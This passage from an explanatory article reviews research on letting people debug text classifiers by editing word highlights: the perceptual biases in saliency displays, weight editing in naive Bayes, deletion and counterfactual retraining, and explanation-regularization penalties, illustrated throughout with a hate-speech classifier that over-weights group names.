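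Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since every word gets the same amount of space for its bar, but most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the errors they expected. This stopped ratings from drifting over the session but introduced a different distortion from word length.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the rating task with Wikipedia sentences, analysing ratings from 64 participants who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores. In the random-colour experiment, a moderately coloured word seemed more important when the word to its left had a stronger colour and the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". When the words did not form a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour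 made the word seem less important. The SHAP experiment also found effects from neighbours, but in different positions.

A strong colour on "Muslim" could therefore make an annotator think "neighbours" also influenced the prediction, and the annotator might strike out both. Neither study had people correct a model, so it is unclear how often such misreadings would change an edit. They probably matter most for words with middling scores, where the annotator has to decide whether the word affected the prediction at all.

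### Whether highlights help people understand a classifier

An annotator might read every colour correctly and still not understand what the model will do with another text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that separated real hotel reviews from fake ones. People get about 60% right on this task, while BERT, an early pre-trained transformer, got 89.8%. The researchers chose the task partly because participants would have few preconceptions about which words mattered.

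The researchers recruited 173 crowdworkers and divided them into groups of about 25. Each person first guessed the classifier's prediction for a review, then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience the review described. The software updated the prediction after each edit. Participants saw explanations for 20 practice reviews but not for 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews.

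None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the model's verdict. People guessed BERT's verdict correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% of the time with them. The editing task produced larger differences, shown here as the percentage of reviews on which people reversed BERT's verdict.

| Explanation for BERT | Practice, explanation visible | Test, explanation hidden |
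|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of key words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

The simpler model was a linear classifier trained to imitate BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews. The list gave the classifier's 20 strongest words for each verdict. Only the group that saw this list reversed significantly more test verdicts than the group that saw no explanation. So people learned something from the global explanation that they could use on new texts, but not from the local highlights from LIME and integrated gradients.

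Debugging resembles the practice round more closely, because annotators normally have the highlight in front of them. Integrated gradients helped in that round, but LIME did not. People still followed LIME's highlights readily, and 67% of the words they replaced first were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words in the review. These edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods. LIME does well in some deletion tests for faithfulness, but such results evidently do not guarantee that people can use its highlights.

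It's hard to know how far this applies to hate speech. Arora and colleagues measured whether people could manipulate a classifier, and their participants had little basis for deciding which words *should* indicate a fake review. A reader of the bakery sentence can judge the highlighted word without predicting anything about the classifier.

### Bugs that nobody suspects

Many people already expect a hate-speech classifier to have trouble with the word "Muslim". An unfamiliar shortcut would be harder to recognize. If the classifier had learned from posts about which group secretly "runs" the banks, and flagged the bakery sentence because of "run", the annotator might dismiss the highlight on such an ordinary word as noise.

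In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied unsuspected shortcuts in image classifiers. They planted signals in the training pictures, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, so that the models learned to rely on them. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals.

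Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With one type, a gradient-based method that highlights parts of a picture much as text methods highlight words, the median stayed at 3 even among people who had been warned. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and saw an explanation that measured the influence of named concepts.

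In separate tests on the models, highlights often marked the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it, so an annotator could strike out a signal that had done no harm.

Shortcuts might be easier to spot in text than in images. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar tests on text by Bastings and colleagues, where a highlighting method's success depended on the task, the dataset and the type of shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowdworkers removed harmful words without a list of the shortcuts. But they knew to look for faults because their task was to find words that should not have counted, whereas Adebayo's participants had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong.

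Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a shortcut to examine highlights on inputs that contain it. For the invented bug, a developer could show the annotator several harmless sentences containing "run". If the word is strongly highlighted every time, the highlight no longer looks like noise.

### When annotators mark different words

People who agree on a label may still give different reasons for it. Suppose three annotators all call "My Muslim neighbours are vermin and should leave the bakery" hateful. Amira marks "vermin", Ben marks "vermin", "should" and "leave", and Chloe marks "Muslim" and "vermin". Dividing the number of words each pair shares by the number of distinct words they mark, as in the comparison of attribution methods, gives 1/3 for Amira and Ben, 1/2 for Amira and Chloe, and 1/4 for Ben and Chloe. The average is only 0.36.

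A majority vote keeps only "vermin". It discards Ben's point that the sentence calls for people to leave, which would be hostile even without the insult, and Chloe's point that the insult targets a religious group. If Amira had overlooked "vermin" and marked "leave", the vote would keep both words, so one person's choice can change the result considerably. When each annotator marks a different but sufficient reason, no word gets a majority.

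Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on collective feedback because individual feedback can be incomplete or wrong. Voting filters out slips, such as a stray click on "bakery", but it can also discard a mark from the only annotator who understands the text. For example, two annotators who don't know that a group has reclaimed a slur can outvote one who does. Recording the proportion of annotators who marked each word would preserve more information, with 1 for "vermin" and 1/3 for each of the other marked words. But a score of 1/3 doesn't show whether one annotator slipped or had a good reason that the other two missed.

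Unmarked words are also ambiguous, because a person may stop highlighting after finding one good reason. Software that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant could therefore remove real evidence. Hartmann and Sonntag list incompleteness and subjectivity among the limits of human explanations. They cite experiments by Carton and colleagues in which human highlights did not always contain enough evidence for a model to reach its answer, but could still improve a model.

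Adding annotators would not solve the problem if they all misread the display in the same way. If most people don't believe that a full stop mattered, the vote will miss it however many take part. Schuff and colleagues suspect that errors based on people's own beliefs vary more from person to person, and suggest adjusting the display to each reader. For errors caused by word length, replacing the coloured boxes with bars would probably help more than adding annotators.

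## Turning word edits into new weights or new training data

After an annotator strikes out a word, software has to update the classifier to reflect the edit. This is easiest when the classifier stores a readable weight for each word, because the annotator can change it directly. Otherwise, the software can change the classifier's training texts.

### Editing a weight in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes classifies a text by how often its words appear in each class. For a text *d* and a class *c*,

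P(*c* | *d*) ∝ P(*c*) × ∏ P(*w* | *c*)

where P(*c*) is the share of training texts in the class and the product runs over the words *w* in the text. The software estimates each word's probability by counting:

P(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (the sum of *p* + *F* over all words in class *c*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word appears in the class's training texts. The smoothing term *p*, usually 1, adds imaginary occurrences so that a word missing from one class doesn't reduce the whole product to zero.

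In an invented training set, the denominator is 10,000 for both classes. "Muslim" appears 39 times in hateful comments and 4 times in harmless ones. Adding one to each count gives probabilities of 40/10,000 and 5/10,000, so the word favours hate by 8 to 1. "Neighbours" and "bakery" each favour harmless by 2 to 1, and the other words in the bakery sentence are neutral. If the classes are the same size, the odds of hate are 8 × ½ × ½ = 2, or a probability of 0.67.

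An annotator who thinks the group's name should not count can raise the word's smoothing term in the harmless class from 1 to 36 without retraining the model. The word is then about equally likely in both classes, the odds drop to about 0.25, and the probability of hate drops to about 0.20.

### The "Why" questions

In 2009, Kulesza and colleagues built an email program that sorted messages into folders and let users adjust the weights it gave to words. Users could ask it nine kinds of question, such as "Why will this message be filed to Personal?" The program answered in text, and for three of the questions it also drew a bar for each word between "Required" and "Forbidden". The bar's position showed the probability that a message in that folder would contain the word. When a user dragged a bar, the program recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox and highlighted the ones that had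 changed.

Editing one word's weight often isn't enough to change where a program files a message. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a user lowers the weight of "please" for the Systems folder, and the program still files the message under Resumes. The paper explains that the emails contained about 6,000 different words, so changing one weight might have little noticeable effect. To make the classifier more responsive, the program also used the user's folder choice for the current message as a new training example. This makes it harder to tell whether a later improvement came from the word edit or the folder choice.

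An earlier version blended the weights users set with the classifier's estimates. People found this frustrating because the program did not seem to follow their instructions. Some users' corrections also made the predictions worse.

Twenty-two students without a computer science background used the 2009 program in pairs, spending 40 minutes filing 50 messages from the energy company Enron into five folders. The study aimed to find where people got stuck, so it doesn't show how much the edits improved the classifier. Some difficulties arose before participants dragged anything. One asked, "What kind of words should tell the computer to [file this] to Systems?"

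### EluciDebug

Six years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out design principles and built a new program, EluciDebug, that follows them. An explanation should be true to the model and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the reader. People should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them, and each correction should take effect and show its results immediately.

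EluciDebug used a smaller classifier instead of a simplified explanation, because a complete explanation of thousands of words would overwhelm anyone. The classifier started with the ten most informative words, and people could add or remove words and drag bars to change their weights. In the researchers' tests, expanding the software's own list from 10 to 50 words did not improve F1.

Dragging a bar changed the smoothing term, as in the bakery example. Without further adjustment, such an edit has less effect as training data accumulates. With ten times as many comments in the same proportions, "Muslim" would appear 390 times in hateful texts and 40 times in harmless ones. The smoothing terms would still be 1 and 36, so the totals would be 391 and 76, and the word would again count toward hate by about 5 to 1. EluciDebug prevents this by raising the smoothing terms as the counts grow.

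The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and asked them to improve a classifier that separated posts about hockey from posts about baseball. The classifier started with only ten labelled posts, so the experiment simulated a shortage of data rather than a planted bug. One group could label posts, edit words and see explanations, while the other could only label posts. Both groups had 30 minutes.

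| Average result | Labels only (37 people) | Labels and word edits (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled posts | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier worked, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short list, people who could edit words built better classifiers and needed far fewer labels. They each added about 34 words and removed about 8, ending with roughly 36, while the software kept the other group's list at ten. Some of the advantage may have come from having more words.

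The third row is less favourable to word edits. It compares classifiers trained only on the labels, and 182 labelled posts gave better results than 47. The 47 labels alone also gave a slightly higher F1 (0.87) than the same people's edited classifiers (0.85). Kulesza and colleagues suggest that this group's labels were usually more useful than the other group's, so the explanations may have helped people partly by showing them which posts to label. The word edits were most useful for a classifier restricted to a short list of words, and a developer who can get a few hundred labels may not need that restriction.

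### The 20% rule

Some systems ask people only which way to change a word's weight, and the software sets the amount. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey describes a 2020 study by Smith-Renner and colleagues that also used naive Bayes. When a person said that a word supported one class, the software raised the word's weight for that class by 20% and lowered it by 20% for the other. The survey reports good results but notes that it is unclear why the rule works or whether 20% is the best choice.

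A fixed step suits people who can say that a word should count less, but not how much less. However, an annotator who stops once the sentence is classified correctly can leave most of the bug in place. If the weight is the word's probability in each class, marking "Muslim" as harmless multiplies the odds of hate by 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds. After two marks, the odds for the bakery sentence drop from 2 to 0.89, so it is no longer classified as hate. But "Muslim" still favors hate by about 3.6 to 1, and making it roughly neutral would take five marks in total.

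### Deleting words and retraining

In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiment, people did not set weights. The support vector machine that separated atheist from Christian posts had scored 94% on held-out posts but was only 57.3% accurate on a new test set of 819 web pages per class. The crowdworkers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, and they did not know that the web pages existed.

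Each worker saw ten posts, in each of which LIME had highlighted up to ten words, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. The software removed those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. Workers took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of marking over three rounds.

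Accuracy on the web pages rose after every round. Ribeiro and colleagues plot these results without printing the figures, but they do report figures for a related test, in which many of the misleading words were removed by hand from the training data. That classifier reached 69.0% on the web pages, and its accuracy on the original posts dropped to 88.6%. Shortcuts such as the header word "Posting" raise accuracy on the original test. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), "Posting" also appears in almost 20% of the test posts, nearly all of them about atheism.

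The workers largely agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words removed on an average path, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68. Accuracy also varied less between classifiers in later rounds. The experiment used live participants and an out-of-distribution test, so it is good evidence that people without machine-learning training can repair a simple text classifier. But every worker saw LIME highlights, so the experiment didn't measure how much the highlights helped. People might have done as well with a plain list of the classifier's strongest words.

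### Making copies with the word changed

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, keep the struck word in the data and add examples in which it changes while the label stays the same. They call the method CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. It works as follows:

1. The software trains a classifier on a few labelled texts.
2. It picks an unlabelled text that should be informative, often one the classifier is unsure about.
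3. It shows the annotator the text, the predicted label and a LIME highlight.
4. The annotator corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the highlight includes irrelevant words, the annotator strikes them out.
5. For each struck word, the software makes *c* copies of the text with a different word in its place, and gives every copy the original label.
6. It adds the text and the copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and returns to step 2.

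Suppose the classifier correctly flags "My Muslim neighbours are vermin" but highlights only "Muslim". The annotator strikes out that word, and with *c* = 3 the software might add three copies that replace it with "Dutch", "elderly" and "new", all labelled hateful. If a classifier that adds up word weights gives all four sentences the same score, "Muslim" must have the same weight as its replacements, and the evidence for hate has to come from the words the sentences share, such as "vermin". Teso and Kersting show that the copies push a linear support vector machine towards such weights, although only the copies closest to its decision boundary have any effect.

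CAIPI handles the bakery sentence less well. When a prediction is wrong, the annotator supplies only the correct label, so the classifier again has to work out which word caused the mistake. The annotator can strike out "Muslim" only when a later text gets the right label for the wrong reason. A developer could extend the method by making harmless copies that keep "Muslim" and vary the other words, which would give the classifier more harmless examples of the word. Replacing "Muslim", as in "My Dutch neighbours run the bakery", would teach it little because it probably passes that sentence already.

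### What the CAIPI simulations found

All the tests of CAIPI's corrections used simulated feedback, which Teso and Kersting assumed to be correct and complete. The clearest result comes from pictures of clothing with a small patch in a corner of each image. The patch's shade revealed the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained on these images was 48% accurate on the test images. Adding one copy of each training image with the patch randomized raised accuracy to 82%. Adding more copies raised it above the 85% achieved by a rival method that penalizes the network for relying on the patch.

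Another test showed that the effect of corrections can depend on the model. It used small coloured grids that fitted two rules equally well, so labels alone could not show which rule was intended. Corrections steered one kind of support vector machine towards the intended rule but had little effect on another kind, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

The text experiment used logistic regression on the atheist and Christian posts, with headers and footers removed. The corrected classifier's highlights matched the simulated list of relevant words better than the uncorrected one's throughout. Teso and Kersting plot the corrected classifier's predictive performance separately and do not claim that it improved. They also replaced the word-changing step with a version of Zaidan and colleagues' training method, so the experiment did not test copies like the "Dutch"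 and "elderly" sentences. The evidence for using altered copies comes from images.

### Where these methods break down

Deleting a word works when the word is never a reason for the label, as with "Posting". Deleting "Muslim" removes evidence the classifier needs to label other texts. For example, "Keep Muslims out of the bakery" becomes "Keep out of the bakery", which could be a sign on a door. Deletion may also fail with a transformer, which has usually learned about the word from other texts before hate-speech training. If the developer deletes "Muslim" from the hate-speech data but leaves "mosque", the classifier may learn to associate "mosque" with hate speech and treat "Muslim" similarly. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete "Muslim" from every new text before classifying it.

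Adding copies keeps the word available to the model. It also works with any model, because it changes only the training data. But each edit adds more copies. If annotators strike out three words in each of 1,000 texts and the software makes five copies per word, the training data grows by 15,000 texts. CAIPI also retrains after every answer, which is quick for logistic regression but slow for a large transformer.

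Changing one word at a time can also leave a shortcut intact. Suppose the classifier flags "Muslim vermin run the halal bakery" because it contains "Muslim" or "halal", and the annotator strikes out both. Every copy that changes one of them still contains the other, so the classifier can keep relying on the shortcut. Covering every combination of three struck words with five alternatives each would take 6³ − 1 = 215 copies instead of 15. Changing all the struck words at once requires fewer copies, and is similar to how the image test randomized the whole patch.

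A copy can also have the wrong label. If an annotator strikes out "not" by mistake in "My Muslim neighbours are not welcome here", the software could add "My Muslim neighbours are very welcome here" as an example of hate. Teso and Kersting suggest giving copies less influence when the feedback may contain errors. This would reduce the damage but also weaken the effect of correct edits.

Editing weights directly avoids the copying and the retraining, but a transformer has no weight that sets how strongly "Muslim" counts towards hate. The layers that mix the word's vector with the others also process every other word, so changing them by hand would affect far more than "Muslim". Setting the vector to zero would remove most of what distinguishes the word, in threats as well as in the bakery sentence. The 0.65 on the annotator's screen measures what the whole network did with one sentence. Dragging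 it to 0.10 doesn't change the model until a training procedure finds new weights that produce the lower score.

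## Retraining the model so that its highlights match the edits

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's labels are. Explanation regularization adds a second term, which measures how far the highlights are from the annotator's marks:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between attribution scores and targets

The task loss trains the model on the labels. A word the annotator removes from the highlights gets a target of 0, and a word the annotator adds gets a target of 1. The weight λ sets how much the highlights count relative to the labels. Hartmann and Sonntag call this the dominant approach to learning from highlights and consider it well suited to debugging because people can edit the highlights directly.

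### What one edit does to the loss

"Muslim" has a score of 0.65 in the bakery sentence. When the annotator strikes it out, the squared error is 0.65² = 0.4225 and the absolute error is 0.65. If training lowers the score to 0.10, the squared error drops to 0.01 and the absolute error to 0.10. The total loss falls by 0.4125λ or 0.55λ, depending on which error the developer chose. Squared error pushes large scores down harder than small ones, since its slope is 1.3 at a score of 0.65 and 0.2 at 0.10. Absolute error has the same slope at both scores, so it pushes small scores towards zero as strongly as large ones.

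The corrected label also helps, through the usual task loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the model's probability for the right label. The model gives the bakery sentence a 0.20 probability of being harmless, so the task loss is 1.61. Without "Muslim", the probability of hate is 0.15. If that stays the same and the score for "Muslim" falls to 0.10, the probability of hate for the full sentence becomes 0.25 and the task loss drops to 0.29.

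The label and the mark can conflict when a model is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the model gives "My Muslim neighbours are vermin" a 0.90 probability of hate, but only 0.25 without "Muslim", so the word's score is 0.65. If training cut that score to 0.10 and changed nothing else, the probability of hate would drop to 0.35 and the task loss would rise by 0.94. The squared penalty would fall by only 0.41λ. With λ = 1, the total loss would rise, so training has to reduce it another way, such as by giving more influence to "vermin". But if λ is above about 2.3, the total loss falls even though the model now misses the insult.

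*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six distance measures, including absolute and squared error, and found that the best choice depends on the task. Another of the six, order loss, requires only that every important word score at least as high as every unimportant one. If the important word "vermin" scores 0.30 and the unimportant word "Muslim" scores 0.65, the order loss is (0.30/0.65 − 1)² = 0.29. It reaches zero once "vermin" scores as high as "Muslim".

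The developer also has to decide how to treat words that nobody marked. When Joshi and colleagues train on human rationales, they treat every word outside the rationale as unimportant. If the marks are incomplete, the penalty pushes the model to ignore real evidence.

### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a penalty of this kind to make neural networks ignore misleading inputs. Their attribution score is the plain gradient, and their loss is

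task loss + λ × Σ (*A*ₙ𝒹 × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)/∂*x*ₙ𝒹)²

plus a standard penalty on large weights. Here *x*ₙ𝒹 is input *d* of example *n*, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the model's probability for class *k*. *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if the annotator marked the input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked inputs add nothing to the penalty.

This loss can express "remove" edits but not "add" edits. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs but decided against it, because even a relevant input has a small gradient when the model is already certain, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because people's marks may be imprecise.

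Gradients are fast enough to make the method practical. On a laptop, explaining one newsgroup post took 2.59 seconds with LIME and about 0.0005 seconds with a gradient. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 posts would take about seven hours with LIME and about five seconds with gradients, and training would require new explanations on every pass through the data.

λ is hard to choose because developers normally keep the setting that does best on held-out data. If those data come from the same distribution as the training data, the best-scoring setting may be one that leaves the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1,000. Changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference, but much larger values left a model no better than random guessing.

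Their main test used pictures of handwritten digits with a misleading grey patch in one corner, like the patches Teso and Kersting later used in clothing pictures. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty on the patches, it got 96% of the test pictures right, as did the same network trained on pictures without patches.

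Another experiment suggests that a small number of marks might be enough. It used two-rule coloured grids like those in Teso and Kersting's later tests. Without marks, the network always learned the rule about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in roughly 5% of the grids made it learn the other rule. When every training step included some marked grids, a total of 50 (0.2%) was enough. However, with little training data, penalizing the corners lowered accuracy, possibly because the other rule was harder to learn.

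Ross and colleagues simulated the feedback in these experiments because they already knew which inputs were misleading. They compared gradients with LIME on a classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity, but did not use anyone's marks to correct it. They also warn that marks are hard to specify when individual inputs mean nothing to people. The numbers in a transformer's word vectors have this problem, so later systems apply the penalty to one score per word.

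The same paper suggests a method for bugs that nobody suspects. The software trains a model, marks the inputs that model relied on most as irrelevant, and trains another model with the penalty applied to those inputs. After a few repeats, a person who knows the subject compares the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons. One repeat was enough to produce a model that didn't rely on the grey patches. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one repeat to the next.

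### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a squared penalty to address the bakery bug. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and penalized the scores of 25 words such as "muslim", "gay" and "women", which amounts to striking out those words in every text. They chose the words from the strongest features of a simpler classifier, so no annotator marked individual sentences.

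Such an edit could also weaken the evidence in "Keep Muslims out of the bakery", and Kennedy and colleagues reduce this problem by changing what they penalize. A plain deletion score for "Muslims" is high in that sentence even in a good classifier, because the sentence is harmless without the word. Their score instead replaces the words around "Muslims" with others that a language model suggests, measures the effect of masking "Muslims", and averages over several such replacements:

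*φ*(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)]

Here *s* is the model's score for hate minus its score for harmless, before it converts them into probabilities. In "Many Muslims work near the bakery", masking "Muslims" should change *s* little, and the average change over sentences like this one shows what the name contributes by itself. Pushing that average to zero still lets the classifier use the name in combination with "keep" and "out".

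To measure false alarms, the researchers collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 words. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Classifier trained on Gab | Recall on Gab (%) | F1 on Gab (%) | False alarms on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
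| BERT with the 25 words deleted from all texts | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Penalty on deletion scores, λ = 0.1 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| Penalty on averaged scores, λ = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Penalty on averaged scores, λ = 1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the words worked nearly as well on the news articles, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. Penalizing plain deletion scores also brought false alarms to about 10%, but F1 on Gab was 2.5 points lower than with the stronger penalty on averaged scores, which gives some support for averaging.

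The penalty also changed which words the model relied on. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking by average score, while "traitor" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20. But "stayed" also entered the top 20, rising 5,606 places. It is hard to see why that word would indicate hate, so removing one shortcut may have strengthened others.

Results on other data were mixed. For classifiers trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered false alarms on news articles from 7.7% to 4.6% and left F1 about the same. It also raised their F1 on Gab posts from 53.8% to 56.8%. However, it lowered the F1 of classifiers trained on Gab from 42.8% to 39.2% on Stormfront posts.

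Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and reproduced only some of the results. On Gab, the weaker penalty again raised F1, from 60.1% to 64.2%, and lowered false alarms, from 29.5% to 25.4%. For the Stormfront classifiers, the stronger penalty did not reduce false alarms. They went from 8.1% to 9.1%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it shows no clear effect in either direction.

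Averaging the scores slows training. One pass through the Gab data took about 5 minutes without a penalty, 13 with the penalty on deletion scores and 20 with the penalty on averaged scores. Kennedy and colleagues still consider this efficient. They cite an earlier method by Liu and Avci that took 30 times as long as ordinary training, even on a small network, because it had to calculate gradients of gradients.

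### XMD: add and remove buttons

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) built *XMD*, a web page that lets people without machine-learning training use this kind of penalty. The developer uploads a classifier and its training texts, and the software computes scores with integrated gradients or a similar method. A person who clicks on a word can choose "add", "remove" or "reset". After the last edit, the software retrains the model and offers it for download.

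Edits can apply to one text or to all of them. In the single-text view, striking out a word sets its target to 0, and adding a word sets its target to 1. Unmarked words keep their current scores as targets, so the model doesn't learn to treat them all as irrelevant. For example, when an annotator strikes out "muslims" in a hateful sentence, the word's target drops from 0.75 to 0, while the target for "terrorists" stays at 0.93.

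This view shows only texts that the model classified correctly. The scores explain the predicted label, but the person's feedback concerns the true label, so feedback on a wrong prediction would reinforce the mistake. For example, the model wrongly labels the bakery sentence as hate, so this view would leave it out. If the sentence did appear and an annotator added "neighbours" as a reason for calling it harmless, the software would raise the word's score for hate.

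The view for all texts lists words by average score. Clicking on "muslims" shows every text that contains it, including false alarms, and "remove" sets its target to 0 in all of them, whatever their labels. "Add" affects only texts that the model classified correctly. Any edit that fixes the bakery bug therefore also applies to "Keep Muslims out of the bakery".

Lee and colleagues tested the penalty with simulated feedback on BigBird, a transformer designed for long texts. To test edits to single texts, they trained the model to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST dataset as positive or negative, and used stored human rationales in place of live clicks. Accuracy is in per cent.

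| Penalty | SST (in-distribution) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six out-of-distribution results. The biggest gain was on film reviews, the subject closest to the training data.

For edits that apply to all texts, they trained the model on Stormfront and simulated a person who removed group names. They applied the penalty to the texts the original model had classified correctly, to those it had misclassified, or to all of them.

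| Texts with a penalty | Error measure | Stormfront (in-distribution) | HatEval | Gab | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correct | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correct | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Incorrect | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Incorrect | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
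| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Adding a penalty improved ten of the 18 out-of-distribution results and worsened eight, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. On Gab, accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 67.9% with a penalty, against 64.5% without one. Penalizing only the model's mistakes with squared error gave the best results on Gab and Latent Hatred, but switching to absolute error removed most of the benefit. The tables don't report variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A developer who had no out-of-distribution data for choosing a setting could easily have made the classifier worse.

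Lee and colleagues conclude that XMD improves out-of-distribution performance by up to 18%. The claim and the tables are the same in their 2022 preprint and the published version. The largest gain in those tables is less than 18%. On film reviews, performance rises from 82.0% to 94.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting value.

The only people in the experiments were two graduate students, whom the researchers timed on 50 texts. Editing the model's highlights took about 60 seconds per text, and marking the important words from scratch took about 110. Lee and colleagues used these times to simulate different limits on annotation time, and found XMD most useful when people had less than an hour. Two students are too few to show how fast other people would be. Editing may also produce worse annotations if people save time by accepting the highlights they see.

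Joshi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on XMD, report a more consistent benefit. Across two tasks and six datasets, explanation regularization had little effect on in-distribution results but could greatly improve out-of-distribution results. They tested models on unfamiliar datasets and on texts altered to make small changes in meaning, where a model gets credit only if it classifies the original and every altered version correctly. A few human rationales, or just a list of relevant words, could be enough to help. Time spent marking reasons also improved out-of-distribution results more than the same time spent labelling texts. Other researchers question whether the content of the marks explains such gains.

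### Rules that say when a word should count

An annotator who strikes a group's name from a list cannot say when the name should still count. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, argue that penalizing a fixed list of words is inflexible and covers too little, because it ignores how words work together. In their method, people describe in words what the model is getting wrong, and software turns each description into a logical rule and applies it to every training text that fits.

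An annotator could replace hundreds of clicks with one sentence of feedback, such as "If a group's name appears with no insult or threat nearby, the name should not count." The software would then set the target for "Muslim" to 0 in the bakery sentence and every other sentence that meets the condition, but leave "Keep Muslims out of the bakery" unchanged.

Yao and colleagues also add a penalty for the interaction between words, meaning the effect that words have together beyond their separate effects. A common way to measure the interaction between two words *a* and *b* is

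*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *a*) − *f*(*x* without *b*) + *f*(*x* without both)

Suppose a model assigns a 0.80 probability of hate to "Keep Muslims out of the bakery", and 0.15 if "Muslims", "out" or both are missing. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.65, so all of the evidence comes from the two words together. An annotator could ask the model to keep this interaction but ignore "Muslims" when it appears without "out". In the halal sentence from earlier, the interaction between "Muslim" and "halal" is 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.15 = −0.65. It is negative because the two words provide the same evidence.

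Yao and colleagues report that their models became fairer and performed better on data from a new source in two text classification tasks. In one test, they adapted a Stormfront classifier to Gab with 94 minutes of annotation.

Writing rules takes more skill than striking out a word. The annotator has to notice a pattern across several highlights, state it in a form the software can interpret, and predict which other texts it will match. The rule above would wrongly protect "My Muslim neighbours should go back where they came from" if the software did not detect the threat. Writing such rules doesn't require training in machine learning, but it is more like writing an email filter than reading a sentence. Hartmann and Sonntag note that, in several earlier studies, a fairly simple rule-based program was enough to interpret people's explanations. Such a program makes rules easier to word, but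 the annotator still has to choose a good condition.

### Training the attention weights on human marks

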